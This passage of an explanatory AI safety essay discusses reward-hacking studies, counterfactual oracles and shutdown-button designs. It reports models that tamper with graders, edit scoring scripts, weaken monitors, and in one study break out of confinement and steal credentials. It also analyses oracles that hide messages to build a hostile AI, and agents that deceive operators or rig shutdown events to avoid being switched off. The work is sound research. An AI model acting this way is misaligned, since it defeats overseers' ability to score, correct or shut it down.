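Thaman made the grader harder to exploit by protecting the files used for scoring, requiring strict formats, restricting access to other files, and giving no credit when the grader failed. Together with a few other changes, this cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, even though the opportunities for cheating were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is too small a rise to be conclusive for one model.

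Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the gap between true and recorded scores by comparing a machine learning model's reported accuracy with a reference value. Their agents tried to improve the model and could edit the script that reported its accuracy. Agents edited the script in about half of the episodes, and these edits affected the score whenever it came from the editable copy. When the researchers took the score from a copy the agents could not edit, no edit succeeded, but the median running time rose by 25–31%.

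The agents in that study used two small, older language models on three tasks, and the researchers counted any change to the script as an attempt, whatever the reason. Locking the script did not stop a scripted attacker from reading the test data during training, so that needed a separate defence. True and reported accuracy also differed in 11 of the 240 control episodes that ran without either defence, even though no agent had touched anything.

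Instructions to behave well are a much weaker defence than a locked scorer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The survey also describes AI agents in 2026 weakening the systems that monitor or review their work.

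*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels Dai's two kinds of oracle. A model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, and the other's described a grader that rewarded honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

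The study tested versions of o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so its behaviour depended much less on what it believed the grader would reward. OpenAI, which took part in the study, notes that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

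Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because a model that read them in its prompt might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. The experiment measures only whose preference a model follows, and a model that follows its grader's preference may still leave the record of its reward unaltered.

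Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, observed tampering in a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which they had trained on 80 reinforcement learning environments that they knew to be open to cheating. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its confinement, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

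The researchers describe the result as a model that seeks reward within the current episode, and they found no evidence that it cared about later reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires this same limit, but the limit does not restrain an oracle that can reach its scorer before the episode ends. In tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave, the model appeared aligned, so operators who relied on such tests would not have known that it would tamper.

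## Other oracles, copies and simulated erasures

An erasure hides only one answer, even if the draw, the seal and the record all work. People can still read forecasts from other oracles, and those forecasts can change the outcome used to score the hidden answer.

### Asking again after an erasure

Operators who lose a forecast to an erasure could ask a second oracle the same question, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Call the two erasures E1 and E2. The operators want E(F | E1, E2), the outcome to expect if they read neither answer. If they always consult the second oracle after losing the first answer, the first oracle will honestly forecast E(F | E1) instead, the outcome to expect when they have lost the first answer but usually read the second.

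In the company example, profit is 10 if nobody reads a forecast and 7 + 0.6o if people read a forecast of o. The second oracle forecasts 10, and reading that forecast raises the profit to 13. If ε is 0.01 for both oracles, the first oracle forecasts 12.97. If the operators would ask up to two more times after an erasure, the first forecast rises to 14.76, and with five more times it rises to 16.90. With no limit on how often they would ask, it reaches 17.5 for any ε below 1, and 17.5 is the only forecast that comes true when people read it. None of these oracles manipulates anybody, since each one honestly forecasts a world that contains the next one's answer.

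One forum user asked how asking again could go wrong, using the example of a person who will succeed unless an oracle predicts failure. The second oracle predicts success, because the person succeeds if both answers stay hidden. The first oracle also predicts success, because the person succeeds whether they hear nothing or hear a prediction of success. Asking again is harmless here because an honest forecast doesn't change the outcome.

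In the newspaper example, where a published forecast comes true only if it is 10%, 60% or 90%, repeating the question can change the outcome greatly. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 62% if nobody reads a forecast. One repeated question moves the first oracle's forecast only to 62.4%, but unlimited repetition moves it to 90%. If the chance had been 58%, unlimited repetition would move the forecast to 10%.

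In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post announcing the design, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world in which n erasures happen in a row, which has probability εⁿ and would probably leave Alice behaving in very frustrated ways. With ε at 0.01 and three questions, the probability is one in a million. He would rather reduce ε. Two oracles consulted in turn, each with ε at 0.1, leave the operators without an answer once in 100 episodes, as does a single oracle with ε at 0.01. The single oracle gives an uncontaminated forecast, but a smaller ε also increases the gain from leaks and forgeries.

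Operators may break the rule without noticing. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* expects them to repeat a question in other words or in smaller parts, and warns that answers to related questions can reveal the hidden answer. Armstrong's *Contest* allowed one run per episode, and entrants had to justify using several oracles on one problem.

### Separate groups and a shared draw

Contamination can also occur when every group follows the rule. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market, with separate random draws. When one group erases an answer, people still read the others, so each oracle learns from episodes that other oracles have influenced. The commenter expected the oracles to eventually make manipulative predictions. Dai asked for a specific example, and the commenter could offer only the familiar one of a predicted crash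 that investors bring about.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the mechanism more fully. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's. If one forecast would not come true once published, the other oracle changes its own forecast to account for the result, and the process stops only at forecasts that come true when published.

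The company model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that people react to the average of the forecasts they read, and let q be the probability that the other group's answer is also hidden when one group has an erasure. If both oracles settle on the same forecast o, then

o = (1 − q)(7 + 0.6o) + 10q, so o = (7 + 3q) / (0.4 + 0.6q).

With independent draws and ε at 0.01, q is 0.01 and both oracles forecast 17.3. This is almost exactly the self-fulfilling figure, so sealing the answer has achieved very little. If one draw applies to both groups, q is 1 and both oracles forecast 10.

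The commenter therefore implies that all the groups should use the same random number in the same way. A public randomness beacon could supply the number. The groups must also agree on ε. If group A erases when the number is below 0.01 and group B when it is below 0.1, B's answer is erased whenever A's is, so A's oracle forecasts 10. But people still read A's answer in nine out of ten of B's erasures, so B's oracle forecasts 12.7.

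Timing is harder to coordinate. If A publishes a one-month forecast on the 1st and B's oracle answers on the 15th, an erasure on the 15th cannot make readers forget A's forecast. The shared draw has to cover every answer that could still affect the outcome, and a single group that stays out can spoil the arrangement for the rest. Sharing the draw also makes the scored world stranger, because every trader loses their forecasts on the same day, and all the oracles then describe that day.

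Another AI can also undermine the erasure by predicting what the hidden answer would have been. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that if people read that prediction, the hidden answer can again affect its own accuracy. The paper recommends having a model predict a world with no powerful AI systems at all, which operators can't create by erasing an answer.

### When an answer is evidence about other answers

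Influence can also arise when no information passes between the oracles. Two copies of a program that receive the same question will probably give the same answer. An agent that reasons causally treats its copy's answer as a fixed fact, since its own answer can't change it. An agent that reasons evidentially treats its own answer as a clue to the copy's answer, and chooses the answer it would be most glad to learn it had given.

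The two ways of reasoning disagree about the version of the two-box game in which box B holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain that evidential decision theory recommends taking only box B, because someone who does so will very probably find the million there. The same reasoning suggests cooperating with an opponent who thinks enough like oneself, since cooperating makes it more likely that the opponent also cooperates. As Oesterheld notes in a paper on cooperation between distant civilisations, Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality.

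In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles*, Armstrong sketched how two counterfactual oracles could use acausal trade against their operators. Each oracle hides the design of a hostile AI in the least significant part of its answer. If people read the answer and build that AI, the AI gives the other oracle the maximum reward.

Suppose the oracles have separate erasure draws with ε = 0.01, and an honest answer scores 0.8 while one with a hidden message scores 0.79. If people read one oracle's message while the other oracle's answer is sealed, the resulting AI raises the sealed answer's score to 1, provided that answer also contains a message.

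| This oracle's answer | Expected reward if the other oracle is honest | Expected reward if the other oracle hides a message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Contains a hidden message | 0.0079 | 0.00998 |

The message helps the other oracle only in episodes where people read it, and its author earns no reward in those episodes anyway. Each oracle therefore gives up no reward by helping the other, and it receives help in episodes where its own message is erased and it can earn reward.

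An evidential oracle that expects its copy to do whatever it does compares 0.0080 with 0.00998 and hides the message. A causal oracle takes the other oracle's answer as given, and stays honest as long as it thinks the other is less than about 5% likely to hide a message. If the hostile AI would succeed only one time in ten, this threshold rises to about 48%.

For an evidential oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) can fail even when the seal is perfect, because the oracle's answer is evidence about other oracles' answers, which people have read and which affect F. The guarantee therefore requires an oracle that judges an answer only by what the answer causes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* expresses the hope that training will produce such an oracle by default, but acknowledges that a clever evidential oracle would behave identically on the training examples.

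A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a version that works through the unscored episodes. If an oracle is inclined to give an answer that would help every later oracle escape, earlier oracles probably were too, so one of them may already be free and about to release the others. The oracle then thinks it more likely that it will escape and collect a reward in the moments before its shutdown. With the usual figures (0.8 for the honest answer, 0.5 for the manipulative one and ε = 0.01), a reward of 1 would make up for the lower score if the chance of collecting it rose by only about 0.3 percentage points.

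A shared draw removes the incentive to hide messages, because nobody reads the other oracle's answer when this one is scored. But according to the discussion under Armstrong's post, the oracle has to be sure the draw is shared. Otherwise it could design an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same.

The plan also faces practical obstacles. As with control of the record, a question that resolves soon leaves the hostile AI little time to act. The message must also fit in the answer. A price below $1,000 in dollars and cents carries less than 17 bits, far too few to describe an AI. Forecasts for 1,000 stocks leave more room, since the cents alone could carry about 800 bytes, the length of a paragraph, with almost no loss of accuracy. Operators could remove that space by rounding every forecast to the nearest dollar.

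### An oracle that rejects all deals

Armstrong had already proposed a way of blocking such cooperation in *Acausal trade barriers*. In his example, Clippy values paperclips, Stapley values staples, and the two have no contact. Each can make one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values, and if they reason alike, both choose to make ten. Armstrong subtracts from Clippy's utility the number of paperclips to expect if a rare fault had kept Clippy from ever being switched on. Stapley would have made ten paperclips even then, so cooperating now gives Clippy a utility of 10 − 10 = 0, while making its own paperclip gives it 1.

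He concluded that this method fails for oracles, because the hostile AI can probably see what each oracle did. It can withhold the reward from an oracle that never sent a message, so the subtraction doesn't cancel the gain.

Building a purely causal oracle isn't enough either, because other groups may build theirs differently. If another oracle visibly commits to hiding a message, the right-hand column of the table applies, and a causal oracle that knows this does better by hiding one too. In December 2019 Armstrong proposed an oracle that rejects every deal by making its decision in two steps.

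1. The oracle supposes that it, and every copy or simulation of it, will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank. It works out what the other oracles would then do. They gain nothing from hiding a message if this oracle sends none, so they answer honestly.
2. It treats those answers as settled and picks its own best reply, which is also honest.

The other oracle can still cheat by pretending that it would hide a message in any case. The first oracle has to recognize this bluff, even if an earlier agent built the other oracle to behave that way. Armstrong also warns that this is a poor way to reason in general. An agent using it would defect against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma and would try to design a successor without the rule, so training might remove the rule. The oracle must also know which oracle it is. If it doesn't, even causal reasoning leads it to choose one policy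 for all its copies, and they coordinate again.

In *A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models*, Armstrong accepts that results about using oracles safely fail when extended to acausal trade (deals between agents with no causal contact). The original results remain valid within their own model.

### Copies that are certain to score well

An oracle may also be unsure which run of the program it is. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that an oracle that cares only about its current episode might try to bring about many "luckier" copies of itself. These would be almost certain to output the answer with the best score, perhaps because somebody had stored that answer inside them. The oracle would do this to make it likely that its current run is one of the copies, not because it cares about them.

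Suppose that an answer, if people read it, leads someone to run one extra copy of the oracle on the same question with a guaranteed reward of 1. The answer scores 0.5 after an erasure, and the probability of erasure, ε, is 0.01. If people read the answer, the original run earns 0 and the copy earns 1. An oracle that thinks it is equally likely to be either run expects a reward of 0.5 from this answer, compared with 0.008 from an honest answer that scores 0.8 after an erasure.

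This argument holds only if the copy's situation looks exactly like the original's, readers can be led to create the copy, and the oracle counts later copies as runs it might be. An oracle that identifies itself with one particular machine gains nothing from copies.

The reply on the forum was that training penalises the behaviour if it appears in training episodes, so the problem is one of inner alignment, and the commenter agreed. An unpredictable draw strengthens this reply, because an oracle in the habit of giving such answers would also give them in erased episodes, where they score 0.5 instead of 0.8 and training corrects the habit. An oracle that started giving them only when somebody could make copies could still go uncorrected for a long time.

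### A simulated training signal

Wei Dai listed "benign induction" as a further danger. An oracle might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation, or on a "zoo Earth" that aliens maintain, and that its keepers will change its training signal at a particular moment. It would then forecast the altered signal. Oracles on the real Earth would give the same answer, even though nobody there had changed the signal.

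The post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* illustrates this with a story. People ask an honest oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight an alien neighbour or give in to its demands. On ordinary grounds, they should fight. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there are probably many more simulated oracles than real ones. It also thinks the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will reward a forecast that favours surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

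Rare erasures make a counterfactual oracle especially vulnerable. Suppose that it gives a probability of only 0.001 to being in a simulation, and that simulators always score its answer, because they can influence only a scored forecast. Real operators score one answer in 100. Among the episodes that can earn it a reward, the share that are simulated is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9%.

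With ε at 0.001, the share is 50%. If a stock will be worth 50 on average and the simulators would record 100, the oracle's best answer is 54.5 in the first case and 75 in the second. All four assumptions about the erasure can still hold, as they can when a hostile party controls the real record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the related concern that a lucky result from a random number generator may make a model suspicious, because such a result is convenient in a simulation.

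The argument needs strong assumptions. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the original version assumes that the simulators' universe is simple enough to be a likely hypothesis in its own right and runs a massive number of simulations, and that our own universe is also simple and computable. The oracle must also be uncertain where its data comes from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model with a specific and correct physical picture of how its data reaches it would never predict what a simulated source would show. Training gives a model no obvious reason to consider simulations, although a general search over all possible explanations would include them.

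Penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation may not exclude this one. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that a predictor can consider the possibility without simulating a whole universe, because abstract reasoning about the chance that Earth is in a zoo can be short and quick. It also reports Christiano's view that some simple kinds of neural network are probably safe from the problem.

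Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that Christiano's related "Cartesian Demon" argument is flawed. They consider a learner trained to imitate people, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to an oracle trained on stock prices.

The reply in the post with the alien story is instead that the people asked for the wrong quantity. A decision matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute, so they should weight each possibility by its importance, which would make the simulations nearly irrelevant. An ordinary scoring rule rewards unweighted probabilities, so a counterfactual oracle would need a different one. According to the post, though, probably none of this matters in practice in the intermediate term.

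Armstrong suggested having the oracle assign zero probability to worlds in which another AI is simulating it. A critic replied that designers would have to build this into the oracle rather than state it in the question, because simulators could include the same instruction in their simulated questions and still reward whatever answer they wanted.

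## Shutdown events in utility indifference need the same condition

The idea of scoring an oracle only when a random process has destroyed its answer comes from research on how to switch an AI off. An early forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, suggested passing an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone saw them, to make the oracle indifferent to their consequences. The post borrowed utility indifference, a method Stuart Armstrong had devised for AIs that might resist their own destruction.

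A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent tries to maximize the expected number. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch. The AI should keep the switch working but have no reason to press it or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

### Compensation for being switched off

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the explosion made no difference to its utility, the AI would gain nothing by taking control, and the person could still destroy it.

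Armstrong's method uses a random event X with two results, 1 and 0, and the designers make sure that a 1 will very probably set off the explosives. For each history the AI might have had before X, they subtract its average utility after a 1 from its average utility after a 0, and add the difference to its utility in every world with that history and a 1. If the AI expects a utility of 8 after a 0 and only 1 after a 1, each of those worlds gains 7. Both results are then worth 8 on average, so nothing the AI decides before X depends on how likely a 1 is.

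In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study the method in a very small model. The agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a utility function u for its normal task and another, v, that favours shutting down. They want an agent that shuts down on command, has no incentive to cause or prevent the command, builds only successors that also obey the command, and otherwise pursues u.

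The obvious design, which uses v after a press and u otherwise, fails in the same two directions as an oracle with a badly chosen reward for read episodes. Suppose normal operation has utility 10, a shutdown has utility 4, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent's expected utility is 7. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10% by deceiving them, while giving up 1 unit of utility from normal operation, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If a shutdown has utility 20 instead, the agent expects 15 by behaving normally and 18.9 by giving up the same unit to raise the chance of a press to 90%.

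Soares and colleagues therefore add a corrective term to v. Writing a for the agent's first action, the term is

f(a) = E(u | no press, a) − E(v | press, a).

The compensation term equals the utility the agent would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from v. If v assigns 4 to a shutdown, the term is 6 after normal behaviour and 5 after deception. The agent therefore expects a total of 10 if it behaves normally and 9 if it deceives anyone, so it has no reason to deceive.

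### The lottery device

Write p(a) for the chance of a press after action a. The agent's expected utility is

(1 − p(a)) · E(u | no press, a) + p(a) · [E(v | press, a) + f(a)].

Substituting the formula for f(a) cancels E(v | press, a), so both halves contain the same quantity and the expression reduces to E(u | no press, a). This does not depend on the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues u and is sure nobody will.

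The condition still includes the action a, so an agent that gains nothing by making presses rarer or more common can gain by choosing the worlds in which they happen. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. Building a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10, because the coin has landed heads in every world without a press.

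Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, has a more extreme version with a lottery ticket. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. If the prize is $1,000,000 and the chance of winning is one in ten million, the ticket is worth ten cents. But the agent values it at the full million, because the button stays unpressed only in worlds where the ticket wins. The corrective term depends only on those worlds, so it credits the agent with a million even when the ticket loses. The agent therefore strongly favors a plan that almost certainly ends in its shutdown.

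An agent that shuts itself down too often is mostly a nuisance, but Soares and colleagues describe worse cases. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that people press the button. If it expects its operators to shut it down after an event it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the operators.

The oracle has the same problem in the two-world example, where an answer did not change the overall chance of an erasure but changed which outcomes led to one.

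### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong's own version of the method has a further random event, x. The shutdown signal travels down a wire that very occasionally loses it, and the agent changes to v only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The compensation now comes from worlds in which somebody pressed the button and the wire lost the signal. The agent therefore maximises

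P(no press) · E(u | no press) + P(press) · E(u | press, signal lost).

This makes the lottery device worthless. If the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent is compensated with what a losing ticket would have given it if the signal had been lost, which is nothing. The ticket is therefore worth ten cents again.

The repair holds only if the agent cannot influence x. Otherwise, it can always press its own button and rig the wire to lose the signal only when the ticket wins, so the ticket has won in every world that the agent's utility function counts.

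Like an erasure, x has to be independent of everything the agent can bring about, and a constant probability does not guarantee that. Suppose the wire normally loses one signal in ten million, and the ticket also wins one time in ten million. If the agent swaps the wire for one that fails exactly when the ticket wins, signals still get lost just as often, but the agent values the ticket at a million.

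Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for the random event, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly because its probability stays fixed. His other reason is that if the AI worked out beforehand that a 0 was impossible, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. An oracle that gets zero reward in episodes where its answer is read avoids that error.

Even if the agent cannot influence x, it acts on the wrong odds. It gives no weight to worlds in which somebody presses the button and the signal arrives, although the signal arrives after practically every press. So it might offer a businessperson a bet in which it promises to get its button pressed. If the signal arrives, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal is lost, the businessperson pays ten times as much. Any sensible businessperson would accept, and the agent would almost certainly lose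 all its money. Soares and colleagues likewise note that Armstrong's version makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles.

Counterfactual oracles can make similar bargains. In the hidden-message scheme, each oracle gives something away in its unscored episodes in exchange for help in its scored ones. But an oracle that gives one short answer has far fewer opportunities to trade than an agent with a bank account.

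### A corrective term for an oracle

Designers could compensate an oracle in the same way, by giving it the honest answer's expected score in every episode where people read its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing by changing only the probability of erasure, but it could still gain from an answer that changes which episodes end in erasure.

Suppose a stock is equally likely to end at 20, 50 or 80, and the score is 1 − ((F − o)/100)². The honest answer, 50, scores 0.94 on average. The designers also set the reward at 0.94 for episodes in which the answer is read, so the honest answer earns 0.94 however often erasures happen. Now suppose the draw that decides erasures is badly built and mixes the stored answer with market data. After an answer of 80, it triggers an erasure only when the price is heading for 80. If it triggers one in 3% of the cases where the price is heading for 80,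 the overall chance of an erasure is still 1%. The answer of 80 always scores 1 after an erasure, so its expected reward is 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.9406. If the draw triggered an erasure every time the price was heading for 80, the expected reward would be 0.96.

This is the lottery device with a forecast in place of the ticket. The oracle is scored when its prediction comes true and compensated when it doesn't.

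A closer copy of f would reward each answer in read episodes with its expected score, s(o). P(E | o) would then drop out of the expected reward and leave V(o) = s(o), just as the agent with the button is left with E(u | no press, a). The answer of 80 would have an expected reward of 1 and the honest answer 0.94, so the loophole would stay open. The designers would also need to know s(o) before the outcome arrives. Anyone who could estimate s(o) that well would already have a good forecast of F and would hardly need the oracle.

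### Rewards that depend on events

Armstrong and O'Rourke bring these ideas together as ways of making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to interfere with that event. The simplest is a compound reward, which multiplies each reward by the indicator of its event and adds the results:

R = I₁R₁ + I₂R₂ + …

Their definition allows only unriggable events, whose probabilities the agent's policy cannot change. The oracle's reward, I_E · S, has this form, with zero reward in episodes where the answer is read. The robot at the concert venue violates the condition because it earns points for serving guests with wristbands and also decides who gets a wristband.

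A policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event with one defined by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot, the default is to check every guest's identification, and the new event is that the guest would then have received a wristband, which depends only on the guest's age. The robot earns a point for serving a guest who would have passed the check and loses one for serving a guest who would have failed.

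In the model, a guest who looks too young is old enough one time in three, so serving such a guest loses a third of a point on average, and putting a wristband on the guest doesn't help. A guest who looks old enough is old enough two times in three, so serving that guest earns a third of a point on average. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. It never has to carry out the default policy, which would earn −1 per guest because the robot loses a point each time it asks for identification.

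For a shutdown button, the default policy might be to do nothing. The event would then be that the operators would have pressed the button if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't give people actual control. If the agent does something alarming and the operators press the button, the agent carries on, because its reward still depends on what would have happened if it had done nothing, when nobody would have had a reason to press.

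Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual is meant to give people that control. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀. The chance of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest level to which the agent could bring the chance of a press, and the chance of Y₀ must never exceed the lowest level to which it could bring the chance of no press. The agent receives v if Y₁ happens and u if Y₀ happens, and at least one of the two must remain possible after every history. They prove that the agent pursues v once a press is certain, and u once it is certain that there will be no press.

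Their conditions are hard to meet with an ordinary button. If the agent has a policy that would certainly prevent a press, Y₁ has a probability of zero from the start, and it stays at zero whatever the agent does because the agent cannot rig it. After a real press, Y₀ is also impossible, so no reward remains to make the agent shut down.

The method therefore needs some chance of a press that the agent cannot eliminate. Operators could hold drills, pressing the button in one episode in 1,000, chosen by a sealed random draw, and could secretly disconnect the button in a few others to supply Y₀. An agent that can't tell a drill from a genuine command has a reason to obey both. But the design then depends entirely on the random draw, which must meet the same conditions as the draw for an erasure.

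The method called effective disbelief describes the counterfactual oracle. An agent that gets a constant reward whenever an unriggable event happens, such as people reading the answer, acts as if that event were impossible. It does not need any false beliefs to do so. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will someone who knows that the coin is fair but receives the same amount whenever it lands heads, whatever they bet.

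The agent in *Corrigibility* also acts as if its shutdown button could never be pressed, but it can influence whether anyone presses it. Its policy therefore affects both the chance that nobody presses the button and the set of worlds in which nobody does. The lottery device works because of this dependence.

### A coin toss and a command

Designers can leave an erasure to chance because it isn't a response to anything, so no property of the answer should make it more or less likely. A shutdown button that worked this way would be useful only in drills. Operators want to press it when the agent misbehaves, so a press has to be more likely after bad behaviour than after good behaviour, and an event whose probability depends on the agent's behaviour is by definition riggable. Designers of an oracle can try to remove its influence over the erasure, but designers of a shutdown button have to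 leave the agent's influence in place and remove its reason to use that influence.

Removing that reason also removes a deterrent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes an agent that makes money for a user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100. The chance that people shut it down first is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. On average, working earns $100 and stealing earns $3. An agent with the corrective term considers only the worlds without a shutdown, where working earns $101 and stealing earns $102, so it steals. An oracle with a sound draw faces no such choice, because no answer changes its chance of an erasure.

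An agent that acts as if nobody will press its button also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept the smallest cost or delay to make the machines stop on command, however severely v penalised runaway machines, because the corrective term would make up for the penalty. A counterfactual oracle is equally indifferent to what happens after people read its answer. This is less of a problem, since the oracle shuts down before they read it and builds nothing that has to be stopped.

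The corrective term also depends on estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that it must be calculated with the agent's own probabilities, even when they are wrong. If the designers believe normal operation is worth 9 but the agent expects 10, the compensation is 1 too low, and the agent has a reason to prevent a shutdown. Armstrong doubts that people could sort the possible worlds into the groups his method needs. The AI could do it much better, but he warns that giving it the job might be dangerous. If the draw is sound and an oracle's designers give it zero reward whenever its answer is read, they have nothing to estimate.

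Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the corrective term switches the agent from one reward to another after a set number of turns. The agent can't influence the date of the switch, so it can't choose the worlds in which the switch happens. The shutdown at the end of an oracle's episode is also scheduled. Even this version has a weakness, they found, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective term. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the later reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the term.

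### What counts as pressing the button

Designers have to define an erasure too, but they build the mechanism that carries it out, so they can define it as a random number falling below a threshold. A press of the shutdown button has to represent people's decision to stop the agent, which they can act on in many ways.

If the definition covers one particular signal, the corrective term covers only that signal, and the agent still has the usual reason to stop someone from cutting its power supply. A broader definition, such as any serious attempt to stop the agent, would cover the power supply but would need a rule for what counts as serious. A vague rule is dangerous when the agent maximises E(u | no press, a), because the agent benefits whenever a bad outcome counts as a press. It wouldn't need to build a lottery device if it could provoke a half-hearted complaint after every bad outcome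 and have the complaint counted as a press.

It is equally unclear what the agent should do after a press. Soares and colleagues note that a program on a single computer could save itself to disk and turn off the power. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if its machinery stopped at once. If it had to take down everything it had started, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues assume that v is already written, and admit that writing it is a difficult problem in its own right.

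A self-improving AI could also get around the definition. Armstrong expects such an AI to keep the correction in any new utility function it adopts, but he does not think this is guaranteed. It might, for example, keep the correction intact but defeat its purpose by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

### Agents that don't care when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or possible lives, of the same length. This requires neither a corrective term nor a special random event. An agent trained to make money would prefer earning $5 to earning $4 in a two-day life. But it would have no preference between any two-day life and any three-day life, however much money either contained, by which he means it would choose between them at random.

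Together with some further conditions, this implies a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+. For each possible length of life, the agent works out the expected utility of an option given that length. It then adds these utilities, ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

Under this rule, the agent may know that it could prevent a shutdown, but it gives the change in probability no weight. In that sense, the proposal avoids the need for an event that the agent cannot influence. Thornley sees a further advantage over Armstrong's agents, which act as if they will certainly survive and so make long-term investments even when people are about to shut them down. Agents that follow Neutrality+ don't have to act that way.

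The agent still cares which worlds go with which length. In an example that Thornley adapts from *Corrigibility*, an agent earns $2 and then has an equal chance of a worthless third job or one that pays $3. The agent always gets to do the worthless job, but people will probably shut it down before it can do the $3 job. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only when the job pays.

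| | Expected earnings if people shut it down before the third job | Expected earnings if it does the third job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot that costs $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The agent chooses the free robot because it fills the longer lives with good outcomes. Thornley accepts that this is a flaw but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent has to commit to resisting before it learns what the job pays, because after that, resisting costs something and changes only probabilities that the agent ignores. In this example, even a $1 robot is too expensive. He also expects the agent to choose the cheapest method, which operators will usually notice.

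Thornley adds that the most attractive commitment will often be one in which the agent shuts itself down after all but the very best news. He considers this use of the lottery device fairly benign, and he is probably right about an agent that stops working. The same device would be more harmful in an oracle, because people would go on using forecasts that fit only the worlds in which the oracle is scored.

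Selection can happen without any device. Thornley describes a paperclip-making agent that would learn it is powerful if it resisted shutdown and survived. It would then expect to make 10 paperclips in the next period instead of 2, which might make resistance worthwhile even under his rule. His main reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

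The proposal still needs a definition of shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal. A collision then doesn't count as shutdown, so a robot that collects rubbish will wait for a gap in the traffic. The drawback is that the robot's neutrality doesn't extend to someone pulling out its battery without sending the signal.

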